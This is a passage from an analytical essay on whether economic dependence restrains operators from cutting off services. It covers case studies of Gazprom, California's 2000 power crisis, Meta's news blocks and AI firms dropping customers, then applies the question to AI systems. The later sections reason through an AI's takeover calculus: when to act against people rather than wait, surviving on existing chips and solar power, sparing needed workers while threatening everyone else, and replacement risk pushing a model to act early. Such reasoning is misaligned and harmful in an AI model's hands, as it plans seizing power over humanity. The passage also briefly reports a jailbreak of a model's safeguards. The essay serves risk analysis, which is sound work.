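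Whether these items count as costs of the cutoffs depends on who the operator was. The Kremlin both decided whether the gas flowed and collected the tax, so that 1.3 trillion only moved from one part of the state to another. The write-offs do count, because they cover pipelines, storage sites and shares in joint ventures that were worth little once the trade had stopped. Klein and Leffler compared this kind of capital to collateral, and Russia forfeited it.

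The lost sales are probably Gazprom's largest cost, although they do not appear in its accounts as a loss. Vakulenko estimates that an extra 4 billion cubic metres sold to Europe in 2024 brought in €1.2–1.6 billion. At that price, the roughly 110 billion cubic metres that Gazprom no longer sold each year would have been worth €33–45 billion. That figure is too high, because so much extra gas would have pushed the price down. But even at half the price, the revenue lost each year would be more than twice the loss Gazprom reported for 2023.

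Gazprom returned to profit in 2024, again earning about 1.2 trillion roubles, without recovering its European sales. According to Vakulenko, write-offs fell by 860 billion roubles, oil and related products brought in an extra trillion, and Gazprom gained 191 billion on paper when it bought Shell's old stake in a gas project on Sakhalin, an island in Russia's far east. About 500 billion of the profit came from its oil subsidiary. In dollars, the group earned $13.2 billion, down from $18.6 billion in 2019. Hogg describes a report, commissioned by Gazprom, that forecast exports would stay below their 2020 level until at least 2035.

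That report blamed sanctions, but the EU had not banned Russian pipeline gas in 2022 or 2023, and Gazprom stopped much of the flow itself. Sanctions did matter, particularly because Gazprom had no proven technology of its own for liquefying gas on a large scale and so could not easily ship it elsewhere.

Europe's decision to end its reliance on Russian fuel is harder to separate from the cutoffs. In March 2022, before Gazprom cut off Poland, the European Commission announced that it wanted to end that reliance well before 2030. Gazprom then had fewer years of European revenue to lose. This is a version of the last-period problem. Customers who announce that they will leave weaken the restraint on their supplier while they still depend on it.

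The early cuts also cost Russia little, because holding back part of the gas supply raised the price of the rest. Gazprom reported a record profit of about 2.5 trillion roubles for the first half of 2022, while its exports were falling. Only the later, nearly complete cutoff required the state to give up a lot of money, and by then it was fighting a war that it evidently cared about more than the revenue.

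### California's missing electricity

The companies that withheld electricity from California in 2000 had no political aim. The state had opened its wholesale market to competition in 1998, and its large utilities had sold most of their gas-fired power stations to five companies. The utilities then had to buy power in daily auctions, while the state froze the prices most of them could charge households. Households therefore had little reason to use less power when it became scarce, and the utilities had to buy it at almost any price.

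Withholding supply in such a market can raise a company's profit even if it never threatens anyone. Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours at a cost of $40 each and sell them at $50, for a profit of $10,000. If it keeps 200 of them off the market, its profit rises if the price exceeds $52.50. If the shortage pushes the price to $100, its profit is $48,000. The earlier inequality compared the gain from a threat with the revenue lost, but at $100 the operator's revenue rises on the day it cuts supply.

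In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), the economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak compared what buyers paid for power with an estimate of what it would have cost if every company had offered all its output at cost. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs explained 21% of the increase, and another 20% was the extra profit that cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market. They attributed the remaining 59%, about $4.1 billion, to market power, meaning sellers' ability to raise the price.

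Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn reached a similar conclusion in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market During Summer 2000* (2002). They accounted for expensive gas, high demand, fewer imports and sharply higher pollution permit costs, and still found a large gap between actual and competitive prices. They also found that companies had left plants idle in hours when running them would have been profitable at the market price.

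Scott Harvey and William Hogan disputed this kind of evidence in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding in California* (2001) and later papers. A power station may need many hours to start, can change its output only so fast and sometimes breaks down. A model that ignores such limits will predict too much output and too low a price, and the difference between its predictions and the actual figures will look like withholding. Joskow and Kahn refined their estimates in response and kept their conclusion.

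The criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 59%, but it probably cannot explain the whole effect. Federal regulators released transcripts that are direct evidence of intent, though only for one of the five companies, Reliant, and only for two days in June 2000. In them, Reliant traders discussed keeping plants off to raise prices. The company paid $13.8 million to settle the matter.

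The five companies also did not need to conspire. In *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (2007), Steven Puller found that prices in 2000 were slightly above what the companies would have set acting separately, and far below what a cartel would have charged.

California's utilities could not leave the market, so they ran out of money. The state began buying power on their behalf in January 2001. It had rolling blackouts that winter and spring, and Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in April. Prices came down that summer after federal regulators limited them across the western states. Cheaper natural gas, lower demand and the state's new long-term contracts also helped. Power sellers agreed to settlements worth billions of dollars, so the law did impose a cost on them, but mostly years later.

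In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (2008), Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia studied what might have prevented the crisis by comparing California with New England and with a market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Many generators in the other two markets had already promised to supply customers at fixed prices, so they gained much less from a higher wholesale price. In the study's simulations, prices in those two markets would have been vastly higher without these commitments. Generators in all three markets needed paying customers, but those in California had more to gain from making customers pay more.

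### Facebook's news blocks

In February 2021, Australia was about to pass a law that could force Facebook and Google to pay publishers for news. Facebook wanted the government to change the law, so it blocked news for its Australian users and blocked Australian publishers' pages worldwide.

Facebook had said that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds and earned it very little. The block also took down the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, which considerably increased the pressure on the government. Facebook said it had blocked these pages by mistake. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that whistleblowers had accused the company of deliberately blocking too many pages as a bargaining tactic, which Facebook denied.

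The government agreed to amendments within a week. They required it to consider a platform's voluntary deals with publishers before applying the law to that platform, and to give a month's notice. Facebook restored news and signed deals with several large publishers. In 2024 its parent company, by then called Meta, announced that it would not renew them.

Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there on Facebook and Instagram that August. The government did not make the same concessions, and the block became a long-term policy.

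The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, measured the effects in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). After a year, Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They had not made up the loss on other platforms, so their total social media engagement was down 43%. About 30% of local outlets had become inactive on social media.

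Meta seems to have lost much less. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Canadians were spending about as much time on Facebook as before Meta blocked news, according to two companies that track app use. The federal government stopped advertising on Meta's platforms, where it had been spending about 10 million Canadian dollars a year. Officials had estimated that the law would cost Meta about 62 million a year. On those figures, blocking news was much cheaper than paying for it, even without counting the precedent that paying might set for other countries.

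Google faced the same law and also threatened to remove Canadian news. But people use a search engine partly to find news, and a gap in its results could have sent them elsewhere. Officials estimated that Google would owe 172 million dollars a year. It negotiated this down to 100 million and kept its links. The two companies differ in other ways, so the revenue at stake may not explain their different choices, but the choices are what one would expect if it did.

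Meta's removal of news from Facebook in Canada also shows how little revenue a firm may need to risk when it withdraws a service. News was the one part of Facebook that mattered a great deal to publishers and hardly at all to Meta's advertisers. Meta did not threaten to close Facebook in Canada, which would have cost it all of its Canadian revenue.

### AI companies that cut off customers

AI companies have stopped supplying some business customers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had been selling to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company was given less than five days' notice.

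Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude when OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was expected to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the expected purchase as a major reason for the decision, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to a chatbot. The purchase fell through that July, and another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead. Claude then returned to the product.

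OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and said it would not provide any new models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken their contracts with OpenAI. It did not accuse Cursor of anything. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

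The decision put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Some of those users would keep paying OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's help page for Cursor users, updated around the end of August, explained how they could connect their own OpenAI accounts, install OpenAI's coding tool Codex inside Cursor or go through a cloud provider. These routes did not cover features such as autocomplete and cloud agents, which could use only the models that Cursor supplied.

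OpenAI may even have expected to gain. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the move strengthens Codex, which competes with Cursor, and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. If OpenAI acted for that purpose, the move fits the definition of service withdrawal. If it acted only because it distrusted Cursor's new owner, the case is closer to a bank closing an account it considers risky. OpenAI could easily have had both motives.

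Cursor could also replace the models it was losing. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Anthropic promised within hours to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", while Truell said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. The final date was still unconfirmed at the start of September, so accounts from those weeks show what OpenAI was prepared to give up, but not whether it cut Cursor off in November.

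Cursor had this protection because other companies sold comparable models, and the law would have given it less. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider drops them. Competition authorities can sometimes step in. Hetzscholdt describes how, after Meta changed its terms for AI assistants on WhatsApp, the European Commission ordered it to restore access for rival assistants while the investigation continued.

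Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped supplying one company that had become, or might become, part of a rival, but neither cut off the public. Such a customer brings in revenue but may also use the service to compete with its supplier, so the supplier's general need for customers does little to protect that customer.

### The order that stopped Fable 5

The largest interruption so far had a different cause. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later it switched off both models for everyone.

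Anthropic suspended access to some of its models after an order from the US government. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that an export-control directive arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

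The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, and called the order a misunderstanding. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to the models the next day.

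The Commerce Department was in effect the operator here, because its order decided whether the service kept running. It had no revenue from the service to lose. Anthropic did, and had strong commercial reasons to continue. The model had gone to hundreds of millions of people, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the order a potentially major setback for the share sale, though the sale went ahead in November.

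The government may also have been seeking leverage, but this is less clear. It cited national security, and the Amazon report was a real finding, though apparently a minor one. Martin places the order in a longer dispute, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the order was purely a safety measure, it does not count as service withdrawal. Either way, foreign customers lost the service overnight. A company's dependence on its customers restrains only the company, and this decision came from a government that did not need their money.

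### What the record leaves out

These cases show that the need for revenue does not always stop operators from withdrawing services. They cannot show how often it fails to, because news outlets report cutoffs but few other outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 operators could each threaten to cut off their customers. If ten did so and every customer refused to give in, there would be ten cutoffs. There would also be ten if 500 operators made threats and 490 customers quietly gave in. A newspaper reader would see the same number of cutoffs in both cases, although the restraint would be strong in the first and weak in the second.

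The record could understate how often operators use their power. A successful threat may look like an ordinary price rise or a favorable change in the law, and Google's threat in Canada is known only because the negotiations were public. Disguised withholding is also easy to miss. Economists are still unsure how much of it occurred in California, even though they had hourly data on individual power stations.

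Relying on reported cases could make lost revenue look like a weaker restraint than it is. If a water company considers a threat, works out what it would lose and drops the idea, the episode usually goes unreported. But failed cutoffs probably receive more attention than successful threats, which would make coercion look less profitable than it is. It isn't clear which error is larger.

### Conditions that recur when the restraint fails

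Four conditions recur in these cases. The table omits the order on Fable 5 because the government that issued it had no customers to lose.

| Case | Political aim | Partial withholding | Captive customers | Little revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom and Europe | Yes | At first | For a year or so | No |
| Generators in California | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, revenue rose |
| Facebook in Australia | Yes, a change in the law | Yes, only news | Publishers, largely | Yes |
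| Meta in Canada | Yes, avoiding a law | Yes, only news | Publishers, largely | Yes |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | No | Yes, one customer | Partly | Probably |
| OpenAI and Cursor | No clear one | Yes, one customer | No | Yes |

A condition that is present whenever lost revenue fails to restrain an operator might be just as common when it succeeds. Captive customers are the clearest example. Almost every household depends on a single water company, but water companies hardly ever exploit this by shutting off the supply. Having captive customers may make a threat to withdraw service more valuable without being enough to lead an operator to make one.

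Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold more things constant. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak found that prices in California were close to competitive in the low-demand months of 1998 and 1999, when the market's rules were much the same. Sellers also needed customers then. But in the summer, buyers could no longer do without the last few power stations, so holding some back became profitable. Klein's account of hold-ups predicts this pattern.

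Gazprom is the only operator in the table that gave up a large and lasting income, and it answered to a government at war. None of the private companies cut off a whole society or risked most of their revenue. This fits Klein and Leffler's condition quite well and gives sceptics some support, since the need for customers may protect well against the most extreme threats by firms that want money. It protected poorly against smaller threats, as California's generators and Meta both did serious harm while keeping nearly all of their customers.

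The Gazprom case also shows how slowly the penalty can take effect. Hirschman's influence effect requires that a break in trade hurt the other side more, and in the first winter it probably did. Europe then found other suppliers, and Russia was left with pipelines it could not use. That prospect might have deterred a government or an AI that looked ten years ahead and cared enough about the money. One that expected to win quickly, or to need the money less by then, would have had much less reason to hold back.

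## How far AI systems could do without human workers and customers

All of these operators needed human workers as well as customers. Crews ran the power stations in California, and technicians look after Meta's data centres. An AI might eventually need neither, but one need could end long before the other. It needs human workers until it can power, repair and replace its own computers, and human customers until buyers other than humans would take what it produces.

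### What an AI would lose if everyone died

Yudkowsky has compared losing to a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies in a post that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Power stations need crews, and when parts of the grid break, the replacements come from factories where people work. The post estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years. The AI would then need new ones, and much of the knowledge of how to make them exists only in engineers' minds.

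The AI might be able to learn all this work, but it couldn't be sure it had until it tried. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because making chips takes know-how as well as dexterity. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one hiding its intentions.

This is mainly an argument for waiting. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that it could manage alone today and expects to be 99% confident in five years. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of people disempowering it in the meantime is below about 9%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might act now despite the risk. AI Impacts also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. It accepts that an AI without them might not care about its own survival, though such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

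A critic commenting on the post complained that its author had not tried to solve these problems as the AI would, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. One is to live off existing stocks, since an AI with no people to serve could run on fewer chips. If it had a million chips, needed 10,000 to keep running and lost half of its remaining chips every five years, its stock would last about 33 years.

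Electricity is more urgent, because an unrepaired grid would fail much sooner. But a small population of AIs doesn't need a national grid. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on automated industry, allows 12 kilowatts for a server with eight chips. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts, which one large solar farm with batteries could supply. Robots would have to maintain it, and the AI would have a few decades to learn how to make new chips. So the argument that economic dependence would restrain an AI holds well for one that wants to keep computing on today's scale, but less well for one that would accept very little computing for a long period.

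### A cutoff that spares the workers

An AI that still needed human workers might force or persuade them to keep working. AI Impacts argues that this would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the AI would need all of these workers and they are spread around the world. This argument is good if the AI has just killed everyone else, but weaker if it has only cut off a service, because the workers it needs could still have their electricity, wages and ordinary jobs.

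The number of people an AI needs then matters. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If it took 40 million workers, and each accounted for ten people, including the worker, family members and those who feed and house them, the AI would need to spare 400 million people, or about 5% of the world's population. It could threaten the rest without endangering its own supply chain.

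An AI that withdrew services would have trouble sparing the workers it still needed. It could block individual accounts on a payment network, but a blackout would affect everyone in a district. Lee points out that the necessary jobs are scattered, so if an AI needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Workers might also refuse to serve an AI that was starving their neighbours.

If chips last five to seven years, less than 1% of them would wear out during a two-week stoppage, so the need to replace hardware would hardly deter an AI from a stoppage that short.

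Workers could lose their leverage before they stopped being necessary. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people doing unskilled physical work while wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people would not put up with it. Workers who follow instructions through an earpiece are easy to replace, so they can demand less than an engineer who alone understands a machine. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems might keep control of the world while still depending on people for essential physical tasks.

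### Why chips are hard to make without people

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits using light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, argues that AI will depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years. It reports that each machine costs $180–380 million and that ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses the machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Globaia's *AI Chain*, a map of the industry, names Zeiss as the source of the machines' mirrors, TRUMPF as the source of their lasers, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the main chip manufacturers outside a parallel Chinese supply chain.

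Making advanced chips takes more than owning the machines. TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML equipment, but a post by dnhkng reports that in 2025 over 90% of the chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process worked, compared with around 50% of those from Samsung's. The post attributes the gap to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which tool runs slightly hot and how the morning shift compensates. TSMC gave the engineers for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan. An AI that seized the factories could lose this knowledge if the people who have it refused to help.

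The comparison with Samsung also suggests a limit to this argument. Samsung gets five working chips for every nine that TSMC gets from the same number of attempts. This lower yield is a serious commercial problem, but an AI whose only goal was survival could tolerate it. It could also use older types of chip that do not require EUV.

However, Samsung has thousands of experienced engineers of its own. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Chips are in such demand that companies will want to automate this work, so AI systems may already have trained on it. AI systems may also become good enough learners to work out the rest by trial and error.

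### How soon machines could do the work

Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need to run mines, factories and power stations as well as computers. She thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

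Much of their disagreement concerns robots. Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but Cotra accepts that humanoids are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their intelligence, in which case better AI could make the existing bodies much more useful.

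Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth using. He also distrusts forecasts about machines in the physical world. Six years ago he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

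Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is closer to Cotra's view. Some amputees farm and weld using a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work under intelligent control. Binder's cost figures also partly address the worry about durability. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke beyond repair after three months, it would still have saved about twice its price in wages. If it broke after one week, as in Lee's example, it would have saved only about a sixth of its price.

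Production would then have to grow enormously. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled output every year, they would have made a total of 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. This is consistent with Lee's estimate that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. So Cotra and Lee may disagree more about whether the build-out has started than about how fast it would go.

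Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Suppose it has $100 billion of machines, which make $90 billion of new machines a year while $10 billion of the old ones wear out. If nobody consumes any of the output, the stock grows by 80% in the first year, and the new machines then help make more. Binder applied this reasoning to US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. *The AI Industrial Explosion* still finds a doubling time of just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected.

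Today's economy lacks the necessary robots and machine tools, so Binder expects its total output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. The calculation assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost, which Binder says might arrive in 2030 or in 2050.

Chip production may also grow more slowly than other production. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips could become the bottleneck after a few doublings. The reply, which seems right, was that this is unlikely because chips make up so little of the economy's capital, but that the data, which group chips with other products, might hide a shortage.

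| Forecast | What it covers | Estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AIs that could multiply without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Much better AI, which industry adopts quickly |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | The same | Median of 50 years | Cheap, durable robots taking decades to develop |
| dnhkng | AI's need for chips made by people | At least 10 to 20 years | Slow construction and unwritten knowledge |
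| Binder | Growth of an automated economy | Several years to double, then about one | AI that can already do all cognitive work |

Automation could make an economy grow rapidly even if production would still stop without human workers. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one.

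An AI's independence from human workers also depends on which jobs it has been given. People might still run power stations after an AI becomes capable of running them, and if those people disappeared, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed to replace them in time. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate such jobs within a couple of years of becoming able to. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people it needs and track that number as it falls.

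### How machines can buy from machines

AIs could do without human customers if they bought one another's output and used it to maintain and expand their own operations. Suppose they run a mine, a chip factory and a power station. The factory buys metal and electricity from the other two, and they buy chips from it. Together the three produce 100 units a year and sell them all to one another, using 60 to replace what wears out and 40 to expand.

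Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both people and machines as entities that absorb part of the economy's output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply work in return. Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as objects that firms invest in. In Korinek's equation, total output equals what people absorb plus what machines absorb, and the human part can be zero. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, therefore calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand.

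Such an economy can exist only if somebody wants it to keep growing. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that factories could build more factories, or that countries might use them for an arms race. The first reader thought this would be an odd choice if people were still in control.

Whether demand would run out depends on who owns the machines. Human owners may eventually have all the cars and houses they want, although Binder expects competing countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. An AI searching for prime numbers could keep buying from other AIs without limit, even if no person wanted the primes.

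Consumers still buy most of what the economy produces, so most operators are far from being able to ignore them. But some operators could stop needing consumers before others do. A company that sells electricity to data centres, for example, could stop needing households as customers while supermarkets still depended on them completely.

### What full automation does to workers' leverage

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which it can leave at its present level. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, which changes how human work contributes to output.

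In a simple example, output is at first the square root of the product of computing power and human work. With 90 units of computing and 10 of work, the economy produces 30, and without the work it produces nothing. Once computers can do all the essential tasks, output becomes the sum of the two, assuming each unit of human work saves one unit of computing. The economy then produces 100 with people and 90 without them. If computing power grows to 990 units, everyone could stop working and output would fall by only 1%. Restrepo remarks that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in this future.

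Economists disagree about whether people would be paid less. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough that there is always work for people. If human tasks can only get so complex, and machines reach that limit, wages collapse. Wages may also fall earlier if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds the capital to employ displaced workers. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

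Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would not accept less in total. He concedes that this fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other scarce resources.

Trammell and Korinek explain that wages could rise or fall because they are the product of rapidly growing output and a rapidly shrinking labour share. Suppose output rises from 100 to 10,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%. Total wages then rise by two thirds, from 60 to 100, but in Restrepo's model a general strike would reduce output by only 1%. High wages are therefore poor evidence that an AI still needs human workers.

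### Whether the economy could run out of buyers

Some people expect automation to undermine itself because nobody will be able to buy what machines make. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners buy 200 items between them, so most of the machines' capacity to produce 10,000 goes unused.

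His model makes output depend on spending. Let B be the amount people spend regardless of their income, and m the share of each additional dollar of income that the economy spends. Then

output = B / (1 − m)

Suppose that workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 20 cents. Then m, the share of each extra dollar of income that is spent, is 0.62. If B, the spending that doesn't depend on income, is 38, output is 100. Now suppose automation cuts the workers' share to 5%, which reduces m to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise B only slightly, to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52.

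The result depends heavily on how much the owners spend. In the same example, output would not fall if owners spent at least 58 cents of each extra dollar. If AIs were the owners and spent most of their income on chips and electricity, they would easily pass that level.

Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely even with human owners. The owners would have to run out of things to want, but people have kept finding new ones, such as air conditioning and international travel. The owners' savings would also have to go uninvested. Interest rates would normally fall until somebody borrowed the savings, so a collapse in the model requires a limit on how far rates can fall. In a version of the model with investment, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to over 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities. Binder's analysis describes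 such opportunities, since an economy that can build its own workers can profitably reinvest half its output or more.

Demand would collapse only if governments also failed to respond. In Empiricrafting's interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas agrees that a central bank or government spending could probably prevent the collapse. He proposes a public fund that would give everyone a stake in the machines.

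Imas also discusses a slower decline, based on a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. Young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation of machines. If automation reduces wages, young people save less, and the economy ends up with fewer machines. An AI that reinvested its own earnings would avoid this problem too.

dnhkng gives a more practical reason why AIs might need human buyers. Chip factories become unsustainable if they use less than 50–60% of their capacity, and their suppliers serve other industries as well. A company that makes chemicals for cars and medical devices might close a product line when those markets shrink, even if AI companies were willing to pay for it. Finding and approving a replacement supplier can take two or three years.

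That is a real danger during a fast transition, but the post's own figures suggest that a total collapse is unlikely. The post puts worldwide spending on chips in 2024 at $656 billion, including $100–120 billion from consumers, and estimates that the industry needs at least $300 billion. If consumers stopped buying altogether, more than $500 billion would remain. The post gets close to the minimum only by assuming that companies and governments also cut their spending by half or more, and companies that owned valuable AI would have strong reasons not to.

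### Which need could end first

If AIs stopped needing human customers before they stopped needing human workers, people would have to rely on their power as workers. Binder describes an early build-out in which investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building crews, the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories for a while. Workers would then matter more to the economy and consumers less. Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs, which would have a similar result.

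In that situation a strike could replace lost sales as the main deterrent. The operator described earlier, which relies mainly on data centres, would lose at most $100 million by cutting off households, so a threat worth $300 million would pay. But if its remaining workers went on strike and each month without them cost it $20 million, the threat would become unprofitable after ten months. The workers would have to hold out that long on behalf of other people, while the operator offered to keep supplying the workers' own homes. Retired people, children and the unemployed would depend entirely on the workers' willingness to keep striking.

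If AIs stopped needing human workers before they stopped needing customers, they would be restrained much as a power company is today. An automated operator would lose revenue by cutting people off, but it would have little reason to protect those without money, and strikes would no longer help them. This restraint could also be short-lived, because once wages disappeared, only people with property or an income from the state would be worth keeping as customers.

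A government could keep everyone else solvent by taxing AI companies and paying the money out as benefits. An operator's revenue from those people would then come partly from its own taxes. Suppose it paid $50 million a year in tax, and the recipients spent all of it on the operator's electricity, which cost $30 million to produce. The operator would make $20 million from these customers, so it would want to keep them if it had to pay the tax anyway. If it could refuse to pay the tax, it would be $30 million a year better off without them.

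## Whether AI systems act as if revenue and future dealings matter to them

An AI operator would weigh taxes against sales only if it had a stake in the money. Today's models have no stake, because customers pay the company that sells access to a model and the model receives nothing. Salib told Filan that banks are probably not allowed to open accounts for AI systems. In the worked example with future rents of $500 million, the company would bear the entire $500 million loss if a cutoff drove every customer away.

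The model is like an unpaid employee who can shut off a power company's supply. The employee may have good reasons to leave the power on, such as pride in the job or concern for people who would lose their heating, but the company's income isn't one of them. The company needs its customers, but that protects them only while its managers can overrule the employee.

A model could still lose indirectly from a cutoff, because the company may replace or retrain it if sales collapse. The loss depends on how long the model would otherwise have lasted. If the company already plans to replace it in six months, a cutoff can shorten its operation by at most six months, however many years of revenue the company loses. Good sales don't guarantee survival. GPT-4 was a great commercial success, yet Salib recalled OpenAI's chief executive announcing that it would go onto a hard drive for future historians.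 High revenue may also hasten a model's replacement by paying for its successor.

A model might protect income that it will never receive, because its training includes much human writing about businesses that guard their reputations and because developers reward it for doing tasks well. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in simple games and in businesses that models run.

### Games with a known last round

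In a repeated game, a model restrained only by the prospect of future dealings should cooperate while rounds remain and stop when it knows none are left, which is a small-scale version of the last-period problem.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) used a game in which players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds and need it to reach 120. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the last payment mostly when the pool had already reached the target and more money would have been wasted. Another model skipped it 93% of the time, whether or not the group still needed the money. That looks more like a habit of skipping the last round than a calculation, since skipping a necessary payment can make the whole group fail.

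*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that small models tended to contribute the same amount whether or not they were told how long a game would last. A model with 32 billion parameters responded to the length of the game, but it usually contributed as much in the final round as before, even when the prompt made clear that the round was the last. It seemed to retrieve a strategy suited to a game of that length rather than reason backward from the end.

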